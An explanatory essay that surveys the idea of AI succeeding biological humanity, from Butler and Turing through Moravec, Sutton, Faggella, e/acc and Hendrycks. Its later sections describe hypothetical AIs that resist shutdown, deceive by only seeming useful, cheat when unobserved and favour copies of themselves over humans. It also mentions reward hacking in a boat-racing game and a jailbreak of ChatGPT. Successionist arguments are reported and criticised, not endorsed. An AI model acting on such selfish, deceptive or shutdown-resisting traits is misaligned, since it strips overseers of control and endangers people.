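# Machine successors and the future of biological humanity

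## What the question is and where it came from

Machine succession is the idea that artificial minds will replace biological humans as the leading form of intelligent life on Earth, and perhaps beyond it. The English writer Samuel Butler published the idea in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, lists authors from every decade between the 1910s and the 2000s who feared that "machine life" would get out of control or even displace biological life. Other authors have looked forward to machine succession, and still others expect humans to control machines, live alongside them, or become them.

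### Postbiological and machine-phase

A future or a civilisation is postbiological when its leading minds run on machinery rather than living tissue. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the word in 1988 for a world where humanity's "artificial progeny" have taken its place. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay hostile to such hopes, opens with that passage. People who search for alien intelligence use the word more neutrally. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* defines a postbiological universe as one in which machines are the predominant intelligence.

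Machine civilisations may not share living things' tendency to spread into every habitat they can reach. *Against the Empire* (2008), which argues against the picture of advanced civilisations as expanding empires, attributes this tendency to how biological evolution works, not to any intrinsic property of life or intelligence. If new machine minds do not come into being through anything like the genetic lottery, the urge to spread may disappear too. Whether machines would spread therefore depends in good part on whether natural selection would go on acting on them.

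"Machine-phase" comes from chemistry. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, developed the idea in his book *Nanosystems* (1992) and later used the term in the title of a magazine article, *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001). Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced an exchange of letters in which Drexler explained it to a sceptic, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley. In a cell or a flask, molecules drift in liquid until thermal motion brings the right ones together. In machine-phase chemistry, conveyors and positioning devices carry the reactive molecules to each other, and their position determines which bonds form. Drexler imagined desktop factories that would work this way and could build more factories. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together will mostly produce the wrong reaction. He argued that precise control requires something very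 like an enzyme, that the enzymes we know work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make much beyond what biology already makes. The exchange left the two men further apart. Their dispute matters for molecular-scale machinery that copies itself, but a mind running on conventionally made computer chips does not depend on who was right.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that artificial "plants" could out-compete real ones with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, in a passage that the Foresight Institute reproduces. In *Machine phase fullerene nanotechnology* (1998), Globus, Bauschlicher and colleagues widened the term "machine phase" to any material made wholly or largely of microscopic machines. They noted that most living tissue fits this definition "in a sense", since proteins are machines of a kind. They also sketched a "replicating swarm" of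 nodes and struts that would grow by assembling new parts and then split in two, though they called the software problems daunting and had no way to build the parts. Something that repairs itself, grows and divides is close to what most people mean by an organism, so machine-phase life is, by extension, life made of solid engineered parts rather than the dissolved molecules of living cells.

Something can be machine-phase without being postbiological. A planet overrun by mindless self-copying machines, for example, would have no leading minds, so it would not be a postbiological civilisation.

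### Four outcomes, two kinds of successor

Displacement means that humans die out or shrink to a remnant because machines take the resources or roles people depended on. This can happen without any attack, just as working horses dwindled once engines did the pulling. Subordination leaves humans alive, possibly in great comfort, but no longer deciding anything important about their own future. In coexistence, both populations persist and humans keep a real say. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) describes a version in which people grow more machine-like and machines more human-like, "neither merging nor dominating". Merger means that humans join themselves to machinery, or move into it, until no separate biological humanity is left.

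These outcomes can follow one another. A subordinate humanity might last for a thousand years and then dwindle. The scenario in The New Atlantis, in which a few people survive in "zoo-like or reservation settings", is a borderline case between subordination and displacement.

A successor is any being or population that takes over humanity's leading role. It could be an AI that engineers design or train from scratch, which was never a particular human being. It could also descend from human minds, either as an upload (a mind copied into software and run on a computer) or as a person transformed by successive replacements of body and brain. This difference strongly affects what people count as extinction. Someone who believes that an accurate copy of a mind is the same person can think humanity has survived in a world of uploads. The New Atlantis takes the contrary view, comparing the link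 between a person and that person's machine version to the thin link between an adult and a baby in an old photograph. On that view, the people who were uploaded have not survived.

Uploads could also displace the humans who declined to upload, so knowing a successor's origin is not enough to predict how it would treat others.

### Will it happen, and would it be bad?

Answering one of these two questions does not answer the other, though debates about succession often conflate them. The first depends on facts about technology, competition and control, while the second depends on what makes a future worth having and whether machines would have experiences that matter. Displacement could be inevitable and still be a catastrophe, as death is for most people. Nor would the fact that it would be a catastrophe be evidence that anything will prevent it.

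The New Atlantis essay accuses the enthusiasts of blurring the line between predicting human extinction and wanting it, by presenting their wish as an evolutionary necessity. It also shows how the two questions are connected. As long as people can still refuse to be replaced, it is worth arguing about whether replacement would be good before anyone brings it about. Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by AI would be good or at least acceptable. It doesn't itself predict that this will happen, although its holders usually think it will.

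| View | Will machines replace or rule humans? | Would that be bad? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are humanity's natural heirs | Yes | No |
| Evolution favours selfish machines | Probably, unless humans restrain the competition | Yes |
| Humans breed AI and can keep it tame | No, while they control its copying | Yes |
| Institutions stop needing people, with no hostile machine involved | Probably, if nothing counters the drift | Yes |
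| Humans and machines live side by side | No | Yes |
| Humans merge with machines | In a way, since biological humanity fades out | No, if the people carry on |

It would be perfectly consistent to think that machines would make splendid heirs and will never inherit.

### Natural selection without DNA

Several of these views rely on evolution. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard account of what it requires in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Members of a population must differ from one another (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population (heredity). And some variants must leave more offspring than others because of those differences (differential reproduction). Selection stops if any of these conditions is missing. If all members are identical, there are no differences to select among. If offspring don't inherit a useful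 trait, it disappears when its owner dies. And if traits don't affect reproduction, they become more or less common only by chance.

When all three conditions hold, small advantages compound. Suppose each individual of variant A leaves an average of *a* copies of itself per round, and each individual of variant B leaves *b*. After *t* rounds, the ratio of A to B is the starting ratio multiplied by (*a*/*b*)^*t*. If A starts as 1 per cent of the population and leaves 10 per cent more copies per round than B, it makes up about 54 per cent of the population after 50 rounds and over 99 per cent after 100.

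The conditions don't require genes, cells or chemistry. Lewontin noted that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance, and Darwin worked out his theory without knowing the mechanism. The economist Alfred Marshall saw the point about a century before Lewontin. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) recounts a talk from around 1867 in which the young Marshall imagined a thinking machine of wheels and bands that could make others like itself. The descendants would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest. Marshall observed that natural selection "involves only purely mechanical agencies".

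Programs that copy themselves date from the 1960s, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, and around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray let such programs evolve. His system, Tierra, started with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself into free memory. Random changes to the code made the programs vary, and each copy inherited its parent's code, including any errors. When memory filled up, a routine that Ray named the reaper deleted programs, generally the oldest and most faulty first, so programs that copied themselves quickly and accurately left more descendants. Parasites that Ray had not written soon evolved. These were programs of 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' code instead.

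*Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) takes the argument much further. It places brains and electronic computers on one tree of life, with the early computer ENIAC as an ancestor, and holds that the same laws govern the evolution of both. Lewontin's conditions alone do not support those claims. They show that machines could evolve by natural selection if they copied themselves with heritable differences, but not whether the machines people actually build do so, or who or what decides which ones get copied.

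### From Butler to Turing

Samuel Butler sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. It traces a "mechanical kingdom" from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. Butler wrote that usefulness to man has shaped machines as natural selection has shaped animals and plants. He argued that people were nonetheless "creating our own successors", because every year they gave machines more of the self-regulating power that would one day do for machines what intellect does for humans. He expected man to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

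Butler guessed that the machines would treat humans kindly. He reasoned that humans treat their livestock well on the whole, and that machines would have the same motive, since "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". They would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. But a farmer's dependence on a herd protects its numbers and does little for its freedom or for any single cow, so humans would be subordinate even in the happy version of Butler's future. He also expected the dependence to last only until machines could reproduce on their own, an ability he thought people were eager to give them. Butler closes the letter by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

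It is uncertain how seriously Butler meant all this. Some reviewers took his later chapters on machines for a joke at Darwin's expense, which he denied. He certainly kept changing his mind. A second letter, in 1865, treated machines as extensions of the human body that improve their owners, which is an early form of the merger view. The machine chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Taylor and Dorin describe them, are darker. Machines evolve as parasites, feeding on "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests", while market competition drives people to make them breed better and better. Butler also answered the objection that no machine gives birth to its own kind. Bees help flowers reproduce, and one machine can likewise help to produce a very different one, so that whole groups of machines reproduce together. The Erewhonians, persuaded by such arguments,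 have destroyed most of their machinery.

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal was more hopeful. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) he imagined people replacing their organs with synthetic parts and living in hollow globes in space, each about ten miles across. Their inhabitants would build more globes and compete for sunlight and asteroid material. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", he wrote, and mechanical man the true continuation. He expected people to use synthetic life as an aid to human activity, but not to let it evolve freely outside experiments. He also thought that humanity might split, with one branch becoming mechanical and the other staying as it was. In that case, he suggested, the Earth could become a human zoo, run so cleverly that its inhabitants would not notice.

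By 1951 electronic computers existed, and the mathematician Alan Turing, who had done much to found their theory, returned to Butler's idea. In a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he argued that once machines could think at all, they would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. His argument requires only that machines think better than people, not that they reproduce or undergo selection. In a BBC radio talk the same year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he considered switching off the power at strategic moments as a remedy, and thought that even if this worked, humans would feel greatly humbled as a species.

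### AI in December 2026

AI systems now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. At the leading laboratories, AI writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research for the next models. People still build and run the chip factories, power stations and data centres that all these systems depend on.

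## The view that machine successors are natural and welcome

Samuel Butler and Alan Turing expected machines to take over from people but did not welcome it. The roboticist Hans Moravec also expected this, and was glad of it. In *Mind Children* (1988), he compared intelligent machines to children, a comparison that later defenders of machine succession have repeatedly used.

### Machines as offspring

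Moravec starts from how information passes between generations. Our distant ancestors got almost everything that defined them from their genes, but humans also inherit a great deal of knowledge from other people, libraries and, increasingly, computers. This culture still needs people to maintain it, though machines do more of the work every year. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. Moravec wrote that our DNA would then no longer be needed.

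Moravec called this a genetic takeover. *Memetic Takeover* traces the phrase to a 1982 book by the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who proposed that clay crystals evolved first and that nucleic acids, which the crystals had used, later replaced them as life's hereditary material. In Moravec's version, humans are in the position of the clay and machines are in the position of the nucleic acids.

Moravec's claim about the pace of culture has held up well. According to Nautilus, the economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood argue that culture has overtaken genetics as the leading force in human evolution, because practices spread faster than genes can. But the culture they describe is still changing human beings, and its speed is not evidence that it could continue without them. Moravec's claim that it could is a forecast about engineering that has not yet come true.

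Moravec argued that we should care more about culture than about genes because our genes usually survive us, in children and other relatives, while most of what a person has learned dies with that person. He thought a machine heir could save that knowledge. This is the most sympathetic part of his case, but preserving a culture does not preserve the people who live by it, just as the survival of Latin and Roman law did not preserve the Roman Empire.

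The comparison with children also depends on what the machines would be like. Human children share hunger, fear and attachment with their parents without anyone having to arrange it. Moravec expected machines to "share our goals and values", as quoted in The Futurist's *Robots* (1999). If they don't, they are our heirs only in the sense that they take over what we leave behind.

He was telling people to do more than accept their fate. He wrote that evolution is blind to the future but has given us partial sight, which we can use to choose goals and steer toward them. The goal he recommended was even better foresight, which he expected machines to have.

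### A retirement paid for by robots

Moravec's later book, *Robot* (1999), considers what happens to humans, the parents of these machines. He expected robots to take over essential work by doing it better than people can. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he accepted that they could soon displace us from existence as well. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Humans could first arrange a comfortable retirement, much as ageing parents can persuade some children to look after them.

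Moravec (1993) had already worked out the economics in *The Age of Robots*. He argued that people who lost their jobs to robots could try to live by serving and entertaining one another, but they would still have to buy food and goods from automated firms. Robots wouldn't spend that money on human services, so it would pile up in the firms. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Shareholders could live on their dividends, but Moravec doubted that a voting majority would put up with a hereditary class of owners. He proposed taxing the robot firms and paying out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.

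Humans would keep control through the vote, which robots would not have, and through the firms' motives. Designers would build the whole of corporate law into each firm, including human rights and anti-trust rules, so that it would not want to cheat. If a firm went rogue anyway, through accident or malice, the others would have a built-in duty to cut off its services or suppress it by force. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in bondage, since designers could build a robot to enjoy the role.

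In Moravec's scenario, anyone who wanted to become much more than human would have to leave Earth. They would give up their vote, their pension and the right to live there, and in return get enough money for a homestead in space. He called these people Exes, and used the same name for the space divisions of firms whose parent companies had failed. Exes would redesign themselves, trade, merge and sometimes eat one another, free of any law from Earth. He expected most to remain decent, because a reputation for cheating would hurt them among immortals with enormous memories. But he thought natural selection would still determine which of them lasted.

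Moravec himself points to most of the plan's weak spots. Communities that tax too heavily would drive the firms away. Firms competing for customers would build ever better models of human psychology and steer people with small cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters whose laws are supposed to restrain the firms. His examples of people living contentedly without work include the Gulf oil states, which depend on foreign labour. But citizens there control the police and can deport the workers, whereas retired humans would have no such power over superintelligences. The exit rule would also fill the solar system with unrestrained minds, in an economy that he expected to grow faster than Earth's.

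Moravec expected "tame" machines to support us for a while, but he thought the future would belong to "wild" ones. Humans would live comfortably but as subordinates, and would then be displaced. He thought this no sadder than the death of parents whose children are thriving. But parents will die in any case, whereas a species has no fixed lifespan, so humanity would be giving up a future it might otherwise have had.

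### Becoming the machines

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind-children" for an argument about human limits. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) wrote that average lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum had stayed near 115. He thought memory was limited too. In experiments reviewed by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, people never retained more than about two bits of information per second for long. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to roughly three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

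Minsky's remedy was to replace worn-out organs, then attach devices to the brain, and finally replace the brain itself. He argued that a working copy of the brain wouldn't need every detail, because each system in the brain has evolved to tolerate small differences in the parts it depends on. By the end, people would have turned themselves into machines, and it would make little sense to ask whether machines had replaced "us".

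That is a good answer if the same person lives on through each replacement. But Minsky also wrote about designing minds that would think a million times faster than ours, so that half a minute might seem to them as long as a year. He asked how many of them we should make, and who should decide what they are like. Such minds would not be continuations of existing people. His closing line, that robots will inherit the Earth but "will be our children", describes them better than it describes a person with a replacement brain, because a child is a different person from the parent and can outlive them.

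Minsky ended by saying that we owe our minds to all the creatures that struggled through evolution, and that we must not let their work go to waste. Humans could honour that debt just as well by flourishing as humans. When he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of them seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, though his scientist friends were much keener on longer lives.

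### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, in 2025. That September he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He argued as follows:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus on how to run the world.
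2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

These are all factual claims. The remark about disunity describes the present and assumes that the disunity will last, and the rest are predictions. None of them implies that succession would be good.

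Humanity's disunity doesn't by itself make succession inevitable, because stopping one technology takes far less than agreement on how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against smallpox during the Cold War, and rival states have phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be much harder to give up, though, because its builders would expect to gain so much from it.

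The prediction that researchers will understand intelligence is stronger than the argument needs. Engineers can train a system to do things they can't fully explain, so they might build a superhuman mind without learning how it works.

Sutton's strongest claim is that machines will pass the human level. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, agrees, although he no longer believes in succession. Telescopes let us see farther than our eyes can, hydraulic machines exert more force than hundreds of people, and no law of physics limits thinking to humans. But "we won't stop" is also a prediction about what people will choose, so it partly depends on nobody being able to stop them.

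Sutton's argument depends mostly on the claim that intelligence brings power. Human dominance over other animals supports this claim. Relations between people support it much less, since the cleverest people seldom govern, and power also depends on law, wealth, organisation and force. A brilliant AI that owned nothing and worked for somebody else would mainly enrich its owner. That arrangement might not last if the gap in ability became as wide as the gap between species, and the version of Sutton's argument in which machines replace us requires something like that to happen. But his stated conclusion also covers "AI-enabled, augmented humans", so people who used AI to extend their own powers would also make it true.

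Patel accepted all four steps but didn't share Sutton's calm. They disagreed about the value judgements Sutton added afterwards. Sutton urged people to take "the point of view of the universe", from which the arrival of designed minds is the fourth great stage, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He said that animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can change it. He thought that we should be proud to bring about this transition, that we can choose to regard the machines as our offspring, and that we shouldn't feel entitled to a good future just because we were here first. He also thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad", which made him open to change.

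A transition can be momentous without being good. And Sutton's contrast between copying and design doesn't hold if engineers train minds they don't understand, since he said that people already make intelligent beings, their children, without understanding how intelligence works. Patel doubted that kinship should reassure anyone, pointing out that Nazis were human too and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Likewise, a Russian who was tired of the tsar had good reason to ask what kind of change was coming. Patel suggested treating AI as sensible parents treat their children, trying hard to give them good values without planning their careers.

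Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, but he accepted that people might teach general principles. He added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position, because consent is a formality if succession will happen whatever people want. Most of humanity has also not consented, which is a problem if consent matters.

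Sutton went further in an interview for a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts at length. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that it would be OK if we were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be. His answer depends heavily on that condition, but he offered no way of measuring how good a universe is, though philosophers who defend replacement have tried to supply one. He also asked whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents reject such a button because a child is a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, so the comparison assumes that AIs are moral patients too. Even parents who would never use the button expect somebody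 to stop a grown child who sets out to kill people.

### What would make a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, asks what an AI would have to be like for us to want it to take our place. He calls such an AI a "worthy successor". In a talk described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compared consciousness, meaning the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. Consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Faggella thinks that if AI could carry it much further than we can, and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, we should let it.

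So a worthy successor has to be conscious, however intelligent it is. It also has to extend what life can do. Faggella calls this "potentia", the philosopher Spinoza's term for a thing's power to act and to go on existing. Shapiro explains it, with some hesitation, as "the spark of life".

These standards are demanding, and they give Faggella's followers a reason for caution. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so handing the world to an AI now would risk putting the flame out for good, which in Faggella's view would be about the worst possible outcome.

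Even a successor that passed the test would not obviously need humans to step aside. To get from "AI should carry consciousness further" to "humans should step aside", Faggella needs a further premise, for example that humans would use up resources the successor could put to better use. Shapiro objects to the same step. He asks by whose standard the successor would be superior, and why superiority would give anyone a right to take over the cosmos.

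Landymore raises a different objection in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which is that these thinkers treat humanity as expendable yet give it a grand cosmic role as a stepping stone. This objection seems weaker to the extent that Faggella's case rests on the value of conscious experience, wherever it occurs, because such a case doesn't require the universe to have a purpose.

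### The appeal to thermodynamics

The effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement holds that the universe has a direction and that physics reveals it. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) starts from what another physicist, Jeremy England, calls dissipative adaptation, in which matter that receives a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. According to Verdon, life arose in this way and evolution is a special case of the process. He holds that intelligence finds new sources of energy faster than evolution can, and that markets do the same for whole civilisations.

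Verdon advises following "the will of the universe" by speeding up this process and leaving markets free to experiment. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon thinks intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. He also dismisses the fear that unconscious machines might inherit everything, because he thinks conscious ones would have a thermodynamic advantage.

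England's theory is much more limited than this. It builds on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Take a process in a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature, and compare its probability with that of the same process running backwards:

*P*(forward) / *P*(backward) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*)

Here Δ*S* is the entropy that the process adds to the surroundings, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. On a frictionless billiard table, Δ*S* is zero, and the balls could retrace their paths as easily as they took them. Friction turns their motion into heat in the cloth, which makes Δ*S*/*k* enormous, so nobody sees a game play backwards.

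England extended the relation to compare two outcomes from the same starting point. The outcome whose paths dissipate more energy on average is more likely if other factors are equal, but they seldom are. The odds also depend on how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse, and how much the dissipation varies from path to path.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed reply to Verdon, accepts England's derivation and tests it on examples. If a tree and its soil were sealed off so that only radiation could get in or out, the sunlight would turn into heat whether the tree lived or died, so dissipation gives the living tree no advantage. The same goes for the Earth as a whole. Mercury is lifeless, yet it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth does. To find out whether a planet will develop life,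 you have to study its chemistry, and the general principle helps very little. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's conditions, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies it with energy. Fast dissipation doesn't require consciousness either, since a forest fire dissipates energy very quickly and feels nothing. The physics therefore does not predict ever greater intelligence, let alone conscious machines.

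Even if physics did favour machine successors, that would give nobody a reason to help them along. Infant death was also natural, to take an example from the same reply, and people were right to fight it. A true law of nature also needs no help, since gravity acts on someone who falls out of an aeroplane whatever they choose. A reader who commented on Verdon's notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

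An accelerationist could answer that a universe with more intelligence in it is better, whatever physics predicts. That is a respectable position, but it rests entirely on a value judgement, which makes the thermodynamics unnecessary.

Verdon also appeals to the biologist R. A. Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. He concludes that regulators who suppress variety slow progress. But fitness here only means success in leaving descendants, so the theorem doesn't show that the winners are worth having. Valuing variety this highly is also hard to reconcile with being relaxed about losing the human species.

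### Who holds the view

The best-known clash over succession took place at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. As Landymore relates, the physicist Max Tegmark describes it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, that restraining digital minds would be wrong, and that people should let the best minds win. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of speciesism, an unfair preference for one's own species. This account relies on Tegmark's memory of a party, so it is good evidence only of Page's general attitude.

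Faggella gave his talk about the flame in September 2025, at an invitation-only symposium that he organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. The Vox reporter Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Some guests wanted to enhance humans, and others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI and said that only a select group would make it through. A researcher at a major AI company was content for humans to die out, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. This reasoning updates Moravec's argument about culture. The former congressman Brad Carson came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed.

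In October 2026 Musk seemed to have come around to a view like Page's. He wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Torres (2026) collects the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood Musk to be describing a successor species. This is the natural reading, though Musk's sentence doesn't mention what should happen to humans afterwards.

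It is easy to overestimate how many people welcome machine successors, because supporting e/acc doesn't commit someone to favoring human extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has put money into Verdon's company. But many people want faster AI because they expect humans to benefit.

Samuel denies that the view is fringe, Price calls it niche, and Shapiro describes a small but growing number of supporters, but none of them has survey figures. Torres, who opposes the idea, asserts that nearly all of the 8.3 billion people alive reject a takeover by AI. That claim is rhetorical, not a count, though most people probably do reject one. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who has often heard such talk at AI researchers' dinners and parties, told Price that the believers are few but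 "positioned in stations of great influence".

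## The view that evolution favours machines against human interests

People who welcome machine successors often treat evolution as a kind of progress, and so expect whatever replaces humanity to be an improvement on it. Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, finds this alarming. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that evolution could well put machines in charge, and that the machines it favours would have little regard for us. He doubts that they would enjoy the result themselves, since selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not anyone's life goes well. Arms races among AIs could waste resources and cause suffering, as they do among animals. He adds that even enthusiasts who think on a cosmic scale should be cautious, because they could lose everything through a hasty mistake, whereas going slowly would lose them at most a few colonised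 galaxies a year.

In a set of slides, Hendrycks (2024) reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion: evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour; natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development; therefore, future AI agents will have selfish tendencies. Because the second premise is only that natural selection may be a dominant force, the premises, even if true, support only the conclusion that future AI agents may have selfish tendencies.

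### How AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks considers Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection in turn. He expects variation because he expects many AIs, and doubts that a single one will take over the world overnight. Companies, armies and private users want different things, and will adapt their agents to those aims. For example, one firm might tell its agent to obey the law, while a less scrupulous firm might only tell its agent to avoid getting caught.

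He interprets heredity loosely and calls it retention. Developers can copy an AI, adjust it, or train a new one on its output. Even when they start from scratch, they reuse the designs and data that worked last time. He compares this to the history of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's traits spread to its rival without biological reproduction.

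The last condition, differential reproduction, holds if some AIs get copied or imitated more than others because of their traits, as successful products generally do.

Hendrycks supports this use of Darwin outside biology with an equation by the population geneticist George Price:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* measures how much of a trait an individual has, and *w* is the number of copies or descendants it leaves. A bar marks the population's average. The covariance is the effect of selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The last term covers changes between parent and descendant, such as mutations in animals or a developer's improvements in AI. The equation has no term for genes. It applies equally to helpful and harmful traits, so we can't use it to tell which of them will spread.

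### Competition does the selecting

Hendrycks expects firms and governments to give AI systems control of bank accounts, hiring and eventually strategy, because those that hold back will lose to competitors that don't. A company that has a person check every decision pays more and moves more slowly than a rival that doesn't, and after a year without a serious mistake, the checks start to look like waste. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, since less careful developers will meet the demand.

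He sees the trend in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could read. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger, but nobody could read its reasons in the same way. Language models gained abilities that their developers had not foreseen. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that AIs will gain while humans lose, because an opaque program can still serve its owner well.

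AIs would also evolve much faster than animals. How far evolution goes depends on the number of generations, and Hendrycks imagines several generations of AI passing in minutes. Like Minsky, he writes of machines thinking a million times faster than people.

### What "selfish" means

A selfish trait spreads its own lineage at the expense of others. A lineage here is a series of AI systems that pass on traits, such as successive versions of a company's model. Selfishness in this sense requires no bad intentions. Male lions know nothing about genes, but they often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother will then mate again sooner. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would soon disappear.

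Hendrycks expects several traits that work against human interests to help an AI spread. An AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An AI that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a hospital or power grid depends on it, will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An AI that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, who will then want more copies. An agent willing to break rules when unobserved has options that a strictly honest agent lacks.

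The argument about extra options is weaker than it seems, because a reputation for never cheating is also valuable. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit by breaking a rule undetected and loses 20 if caught. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. Hendrycks worries about clever agents because they could wait for chances that safe. But a customer who could verify that an agent never cheats might pay extra for it, even though it has fewer options.

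In the long run he fears a worse outcome, which he calls fitness convergence. AIs that can edit their own values might come to value their own spread directly, and AIs that still cared about anything else, such as beauty or friendship, would lose to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a similar danger in 2004.

### Why altruism wouldn't protect us

Animals help one another. Vampire bats, for example, feed blood to hungry neighbours. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour and argues that none of them would protect humans from advanced AI.

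Reciprocity works when the one you help can repay you or affect your reputation. We have little to offer an AI that does everything better than we do, and he points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. AIs might still find it worthwhile to cooperate with each other.

Kinship is even less promising. According to a rule due to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative when

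*rb* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely related they are. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Humans and AIs share no line of descent, which makes *r* roughly zero and rules out any costly help. But two copies of one model have an *r* of about 1, and the rule would favour sacrifices between them whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. Kin selection could therefore produce AIs that are devoted to one another and indifferent to us.

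Some biologists think selection also acts between groups, so that a tribe of cooperators beats a tribe of cheats. This would help humans only if groups that included them did better than groups made up entirely of AIs. Group loyalty can also harm outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are generous within their own troop and vicious to others.

Hendrycks argues that intelligent machines' ability to reason about morality would protect us only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and the machines act on them. He doesn't deny any of these conditions, but he thinks it would be foolish to risk humanity on all of them being true. For instance, a machine trying to maximise happiness might decide that humans take up too much space and energy, and replace them with happier digital minds, an outcome some successionists would welcome.

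### Hendrycks's remedies

His remedies are meant to change what selection favours. One is to design better goals for developers to reward during training. This is difficult, as shown by an AI trained on a boat-racing game. It learned to circle endlessly through the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race.

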